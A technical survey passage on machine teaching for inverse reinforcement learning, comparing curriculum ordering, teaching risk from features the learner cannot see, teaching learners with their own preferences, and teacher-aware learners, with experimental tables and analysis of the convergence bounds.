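One approach starts from the omniscient teacher's objective and removes what the teacher can't know. Removing λ leaves λ* · μ(ξ), so the teacher shows the demonstrations with the highest true reward first. A second version ranks demonstrations by their probability under the soft policy for the true weights λ*, which is the same as ranking by the teacher's difficulty alone.

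A learner can also choose its own order. In the self-paced version, it has the whole set of demonstrations but uses only those whose negative log-probability under its current policy is below a threshold, which it raises as training goes on.

Troussard and colleagues tested both ideas on three 20-by-20 grids with 100 demonstrations each, and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 81. They repeated each test about 200 times with different initial weights. The table shows the final distance between the learner's and the teacher's feature expectations, multiplied by 100. The self-paced results are for the slowest-rising threshold, which worked best:

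| Task | Random order | Highest reward first | Whole set at every step | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Grid 2 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Grid 3 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 5.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

Both methods roughly halve the error on the grids, but the gain in reward is smaller. On the third grid, showing the best demonstrations first reduced the loss of reward from 3.7 to 3.0.

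Order matters more when the demonstrations contain mistakes. With 30% random actions on the third grid, the error was 8.9 when the demonstrations were in random order and 2.5 when those with the highest reward came first. In another experiment, a human gave 33 demonstrations to a robot arm that carried a ball on a spoon and dropped it into a cup. Ordering helped less than in the simulations, and Troussard and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations may not have been optimal for any reward in their model.

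The self-paced learner begins with demonstrations it finds easy, whereas the ratio rule favours those the learner finds hard. A teacher who knows the target policy can tell whether a demonstration is hard because the learner has something to learn from it or because it contains a mistake. A learner on its own can't, so avoiding surprising demonstrations protects it from some bad ones. This doesn't explain why the self-paced learner also did better when the demonstrations were perfect.

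The learner's step sizes probably account for much of the benefit of ordering. Troussard and colleagues use a step of 1/t for the t-th update, so the first ten of 100 demonstrations receive 56% of the total step size, and later demonstrations can do little to correct their influence. When the learner set its step sizes adaptively, neither the ordering nor the self-paced selection beat its baseline.

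## What if the learner differs from what the teacher assumes?

The teaching methods described so far assume that the learner can represent the true reward, that it wants to match the demonstrations, and that it treats each demonstration as an ordinary sample of behaviour. A car whose sensors miss something the driver looks at violates the first assumption. A learner with its own limits or preferences violates the second, and a learner who realises that the teacher picks examples for a reason violates the third.

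### Features the learner cannot see

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies the first case. The true reward is w* · φ(s), with weights w* of length one, but the learner observes only Aφ(s). The matrix A, which the paper calls the learner's worldview, may delete some features. A feature-matching learner can then make Aμ(π) agree with the demonstrations, but it has no control over the rest of μ(π).

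The teaching risk measures how much of the reward lies in that invisible rest:

risk(A, w*) = the maximum of w* · v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

It equals the length of the part of w* that A deletes. It is 0 if the learner sees everything that matters and 1 if it sees nothing that matters. Suppose the learner matches the teacher's features, as it sees them, to within ε. Its value under the true reward then differs from the teacher's by less than

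ε/σ + risk(A, w*) · diameter

Here σ is the smallest factor by which A scales any direction orthogonal to the deleted ones, and the diameter is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The proof splits the feature gap into a visible part, whose length is at most ε/σ, and an invisible part, which is no longer than the diameter. The invisible part's inner product with w* depends only on the deleted part of w*.

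More demonstrations and more iterations shrink only the first term. An example by Haug and colleagues shows how large the second term can be. An agent starts in a random cell and walks left or right along a row of five cells with rewards −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner's only feature marks the middle cell. The optimal policy walks to the right end and then alternates between the last two cells. The learner cannot distinguish it from its mirror image, which walks to the left end, because both visit the middle cell equally often. At γ = 0.9 the optimal policy has value 6.2 and its mirror image −6.2.

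If the teacher knows only that the learner matches the features it sees, a worse demonstration can be safer. A policy that goes to the middle and then alternates between the third and fourth cells is worth 2.1, and the only other deterministic policy that matches its features is worth −2.1. The worst case is therefore better than with optimal demonstrations.

An MCE-IRL learner is more predictable. Its reward can depend only on the middle cell, so its soft Bellman policy treats left and right alike, and that policy's true value is exactly zero whichever of these policies the learner observes.

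The teaching risk in this example is 1, the maximum. Adding a second feature that marks the rightmost cell lowers it only to 0.77. But a learner that matches this feature exactly has to behave optimally, because no other policy visits that cell as often as the optimal one. So when the teaching risk is high, the learner may fail, but it can still behave optimally.

Haug and colleagues also prove that whenever the risk is positive, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. Their proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a finite MDP that set has corners, and the result can fail. It fails in the case above, where the truly optimal policy is also optimal for a reward of 1 in the rightmost cell, a reward the learner can represent.

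In experiments on 20-by-20 grids with 100 features, the learner's performance varied less as the risk fell, but performance was often high even when the risk was fairly large. Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative, and a rough calculation supports this. A random view that keeps 90 of the 100 dimensions has a typical risk of 0.32. At γ = 0.9 the diameter can be as large as 14, so the bound allows a loss of about 4.5, while the best and worst policies differ by at most about 5 when the true weights are spread randomly over the features.

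They propose teaching features as well as behaviour, for example by installing a sensor or by telling a human pupil what to watch for. Their teacher chooses from a fixed list of features. If it could offer any feature, it could offer the true reward and finish in one round. In each round, the teacher adds the feature that lowers the risk most, and the learner then trains again. With 70 random features on offer, this method worked much better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than simulating the learner on every candidate feature, which takes far longer and requires knowing the learner's algorithm.

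### A task the learner cannot represent

The carpool-lane experiment of Kamalaruban and colleagues, in which the black-box teacher did worse than random demonstrations, is an example of a missing feature. A linear reward gives a carpool cell with police the sum of the weights for the carpool lane and for police, which is 1 + 0 = 1, but the true reward is −5. The missing feature is the product of "carpool lane" and "police", and its weight would have to be −6 to make up the difference. That weight is larger in absolute value than any other feature's weight in the experiment's five tasks. The teaching risk is about 0.73, leaving out pedestrians, who do not occur in these tasks.

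The black-box teacher got stuck on the police task because its rule cannot distinguish a reward gap that the learner has not yet closed from one that the learner can never close. This delayed other lessons. The learner had trained on the empty highway, traffic and stones, but it still had to learn to avoid grass, which a random teacher shows in one demonstration out of five.

A squared term in the learner's reward solves the problem because squaring a sum creates products. With H and P equal to 1 for the carpool lane and for police, the reward

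−2H − 3P + 3(H − P)²

is 1 for the carpool lane alone, 0 for police alone and −5 for both. The log(1/ε) theorem for the omniscient teacher excludes the failure by assumption, since it requires weights whose soft policy comes within ε/2 of the target policy's value. A practical teacher would have to notice that a gap has stopped shrinking and move on to another task.

### A learner with preferences of its own

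*Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh et al., 2019) gives the example of an autopilot that prefers highways for safety, while the demonstrations show the most fuel-efficient route. Such a learner may not copy the demonstrations even if it can see every relevant feature.

They modify the MCE-IRL problem to describe it. Let μᵣ(π) be the expectations of the features in the teacher's reward, and μ_c(π) those of features that only the learner cares about, such as time spent off the highway. The learner solves

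maximise H(π) − Cᵣ‖δᵣ‖ − C_c‖δ_c‖

subject to |μᵣ(π) − μᵣ(demonstrations)| ≤ δᵣ for each reward feature, and μ_c(π) ≤ limit + δ_c for each preference feature

The slack δᵣ measures how far the learner is from matching the demonstrations, and δ_c measures how far it exceeds its own limits. The weights Cᵣ and C_c set how heavily each slack is penalized. The general version also allows some mismatch without penalty, and any convex constraints on μ_c. Standard MCE-IRL is the case with no preferences and no slack.

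If the penalties are sums of absolute values, the solution is again a soft Bellman policy, with a weight between −Cᵣ and Cᵣ on each reward feature and between −C_c and 0 on each preference feature. The mismatch penalties therefore cap the reward the learner can infer. If Cᵣ is 5 and C_c is 10, no demonstration can make the learner value an object enough to outweigh a strong dislike of its location.

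When both penalties are very high and C_c is much higher than the other, the learner picks the policy within its limits whose reward features are closest to the demonstrated ones. A teacher that ignores the learner's preferences can then leave it with much less reward than it could have earned. Suppose a star is worth 1 per step and a plus 0.9, the learner refuses to spend more than 10% of its time near the stars, and travel takes no time. The optimal policy spends all its time at a star. If the teacher demonstrates this policy, the closest the learner can get is 10% of its time at the star and none at the plus, which earns 0.1 per step. If the teacher instead demonstrates 10% star and 90% plus, the learner can copy it exactly and earns 0.91 per step.

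A teacher who knows the learner's limits can find the best demonstration by maximising the true reward over the policies the learner would accept. If the limits are linear, this is a linear program. If the learner can exceed the limits at a finite penalty, the teacher has to solve a non-convex problem that contains the learner's own optimisation problem. Tschiatschek and colleagues take gradient steps from two starting points and keep the better result.

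They tested this on 10-by-10 grids with stars worth 1, pluses worth 0.9 and dots worth 0.2. Learner L1 has no preferences, and L2 to L5 avoid larger and larger areas around coloured markers near the stars and pluses. With Cᵣ = 5 and C_c = 10, the average rewards over 10 grids were:

| Teacher | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores preferences | 7.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
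| Knows preferences | 8.00 | 7.20 | 4.86 | 3.15 | 1.30 |

The near-zero scores depend on the values of Cᵣ and C_c. With Cᵣ = 10 and C_c = 5, L2 earns 8.14 even from the teacher that ignores its preferences. With C_c = 1, all five learners earn about 8.4 from either teacher, because their preferences are then too weak to matter.

### Finding the limits by teaching

If the teacher does not know the learner's limits, it can discover them by watching what the learner does with each set of demonstrations. In the adaptive algorithm with a convergence rate, the teacher first shows an optimal policy. The learner adopts the closest policy within its limits, and the teacher observes the resulting feature expectations μ_L exactly. It then aims a little higher, at

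μ_L + αw*

with the largest α between α_min and α_max for which some policy has these feature expectations. A binary search finds it. If no α in the range works, the teacher uses the achievable point closest to μ_L + α_min w*.

Let D be the largest distance between the reward-feature expectations of any two policies, and take w* to have length one. The theorem assumes that, as long as the learner is more than ε below the best value its limits allow, the teacher can find a target with α ≥ α_min. The learner then improves in every round and comes within 2ε of its best value after at most on the order of

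(D²/(ε α_min)) · log(D/ε)

rounds.

The proof rests on a geometric fact. The learner's new point is the closest allowed point to the target, so all allowed points lie on the far side of a plane through it, at right angles to the line from there to the target. If the learner gained only a little value, Δ, that line is nearly parallel to w*. The plane is then nearly level, and no allowed point within distance D can be much better. In symbols, the shortfall before the round was at most

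Δ + D√(Δ/(α − Δ))

Tschiatschek and colleagues deduce that all but a limited number of rounds each reduce the shortfall by a fraction of at least about εα_min/(4D²), which gives the bound.

The logarithm is unnecessary. The same inequality implies that a round starting with shortfall h gains at least α_min h²/(5D²). Then 5D²/(εα_min) rounds are enough to reduce the shortfall to ε, by the argument behind the 1/k theorem for gradient descent.

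The constant α_min matters more. In the star-and-plus example, the learner's value starts at 0.10 and rises over the next four rounds to 0.48, 0.69, 0.79 and 0.85, on its way to 0.91. The shortfall nearly halves each round, so convergence is linear. But the best allowed policy fills all the available time, so it lies on the edge of what any policy can achieve, and the room between the learner and that edge shrinks with the shortfall. A valid α_min is then of order ε, and the guarantee weakens to about 1/ε² rounds, although the learner needs only log(1/ε).

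A second algorithm keeps a running estimate of the learner's limits. Whenever the learner fails to match a demonstration, the teacher rules out everything beyond the closest the learner came to it, then shows the best policy that remains. According to Tschiatschek and colleagues, the algorithm stops after on the order of mᵈ rounds if m linear inequalities describe the limits and there are d reward features. The number of rounds does not grow with the accuracy, but it is exponential in d.

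In experiments with L2 and hard limits, both algorithms quickly came close to the performance of a teacher with full knowledge. They clearly outperformed a teacher who ignored the limits and one who cautiously assumed all the preferences of L5. The second algorithm's performance fell slightly in later rounds, which Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute to errors in how the simulated learner approximated the closest allowed policy.

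### A learner who knows it is being taught

*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) changes the learner instead of the teacher. In each round, the teacher picks one example from a small batch. An ordinary gradient learner treats the example as if it were chosen at random. A teacher-aware learner also learns from the teacher's choice of that example over the others in the batch.

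The teacher expects an ordinary learner and scores examples much as the omniscient teacher does, by their usefulness minus their difficulty. It need not know the learner's weights, because the learner reports its current predictions for the batch. The teacher-aware learner reconstructs this score. If the target weights were λ′, the score of example x would be

S(x) = −η²‖g(x)‖² + 2η(loss of x at λ − loss of x at λ′)

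where g(x) is the gradient of the loss on x at the current weights λ. The learner assumes that the teacher picks x with probability q(x) proportional to exp(βS(x)), where a larger β means a more reliable teacher. It then raises the likelihood of the example and the likelihood of the teacher's choice together, which gives the update

λ ← λ − ηg(x) − 2βη²(g(x) − average of g over the batch, weighted by q)

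The first step is the ordinary one, and the second moves the learner further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from the rejected ones. In practice, the learner evaluates the second step at the weights reached after the first.

In the one-state example with target weight 1.386, suppose the batch contains one demonstration of each action and the learner starts at zero with η = β = 1. The teacher shows the first action. An ordinary learner moves to 0.5, while a teacher-aware learner adds 0.54 to that and reaches 1.04. If the teacher shows the first action again, the ordinary part of the step would move the teacher-aware learner to 1.30, and the additional part moves it past the target to 1.84.

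Yuan and colleagues prove that a teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a step as an ordinary learner. The theorem assumes that the gradients are bounded and that the example shown is also the one the learner's own model ranks first. It also assumes that, after the ordinary step, the difference between this example's gradient and the runner-up's still points the learner towards the target. In the one-state example, this last assumption fails as soon as the ordinary step overshoots.

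The theorem also requires β to be "large enough", which makes it much weaker. As β grows, the learner becomes certain that the teacher would pick exactly this example, so it learns nothing more from the choice. In the one-state example the extra push is 2β/(1 + exp(β)), which falls from 0.54 at β = 1 to 0.07 at β = 5 and 0.0009 at β = 10. The proof uses this shrinkage to keep the push from overshooting. It shows that a small enough push in the right direction does no harm, but gives no lower bound on the gain.

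A corollary extends the comparison to T steps, over which the teacher-aware learner converges no more slowly than the ordinary one, up to an error ε. This requires that a learner closer to the target remain closer after the best available example, a property that Liu and colleagues proved for the squared loss. It also requires every batch to contain a near-copy of every example in the data set. With 2,000 steps of size 0.001, ε = 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, a near-copy must be within 0.0125 of the original.

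The IRL experiment does not meet these conditions. Each cell of its 8-by-8 map has its own reward between −2 and 2, and a demonstration is one action in one cell. A batch holds 20 of the 256 possible demonstrations, none of which is a near-copy of another. The learner used a discount factor of 0.5, a step size of 0.001 and β = 25,000, and the teacher numbered the cells differently from the learner. In plots averaged over 20 random seeds, the teacher-aware learner did substantially better than an ordinary learner with the same teacher, even when it saw only one of the rejected demonstrations.

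Some of this advantage probably comes from longer steps. With these settings, the comparison term's coefficient is 50 times the ordinary step size. Yuan and colleagues chose β so that the learner's model initially gave one example in the batch a probability above 80%, but the comparison term still adds a movement several times as long as the ordinary step. Over 2,000 steps of 0.001, the ordinary learner's step sizes add up to only 2, whereas a vector of 64 random rewards in this range has a length of about 9. All the learners had the same step size, so the experiment does not show how an ordinary learner with larger steps would have done.

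People also taught both kinds of learner on 5-by-5 maps with good, bad and neutral cells. In each round they chose the most helpful of 10 arrows. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on all five maps, although it learned less from people than from the machine teacher it was designed for.

### When the teacher is not trying to help

Yuan and colleagues also paired the teacher-aware learner with a teacher who picked examples at random. The learner then gained nothing from its awareness, and they suggest this is because it reads too much into the examples.

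The damage can be worse if the demonstrator is acting rather than teaching. Suppose the demonstrator in the one-state example takes the first action 80% of the time, and the learner assumes that the demonstrator chose each action over the other as a lesson. With η = β = 1, every first action adds an extra 0.54 to the weight and every second action subtracts 0.54, which adds 0.32 per step on average. The ordinary part of the update averages 0.8 − σ(λ), which is always above −0.2. The weight therefore grows without limit, and the learner's predicted probability of the first action approaches 1 instead of 0.8.

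A hostile teacher does less harm if the learner accounts for the hostility. When the teacher always chose the least helpful example in the batch, an ordinary learner barely improved. A learner with a negative β, which made it move away from the examples such a teacher would choose, still learned effectively.

### Comparison with the log(1/ε) theorem

The omniscient teacher of Kamalaruban and colleagues needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations when all the conditions of the theorem hold. Each of the other results drops a different condition:

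| Result | Guarantee | Assumption it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Kamalaruban and colleagues | Value within ε after about log(1/ε) demonstrations | – |
| Haug and colleagues | Final value gap below ε/σ + risk · diameter | The learner can represent the true reward |
| Tschiatschek and colleagues | Within 2ε of the learner's own best after about (D²/(εα_min)) log(D/ε) rounds | The learner tries only to match the demonstrations, and the teacher knows how it learns |
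| Yuan and colleagues | No slower than an ordinary learner, up to an error ε | The learner updates in the way the teacher expects |

Only the first and third guarantees bound the number of steps. A step is a single demonstration in the first, but in the third it is a round that conveys the exact feature expectations of a whole policy, which may take thousands of demonstrations in a random environment. Making the result ten times more accurate adds a fixed number of demonstrations to the first bound and multiplies the number of rounds in the third by more than ten.

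The targets also differ. The learner with preferences converges to the best policy it is willing to follow, which for L5 earned 1.30 where an unconstrained learner earned 8.00. The bound of Haug and colleagues does not include the number of steps, because the part of the gap caused by invisible features stays the same however long the teaching lasts. The guarantee of Yuan and colleagues is relative to an ordinary learner with the same teacher. If that learner would converge linearly, so does the teacher-aware one, up to the error ε, but if it would stall, the theorem does not guarantee that the teacher-aware one does better.
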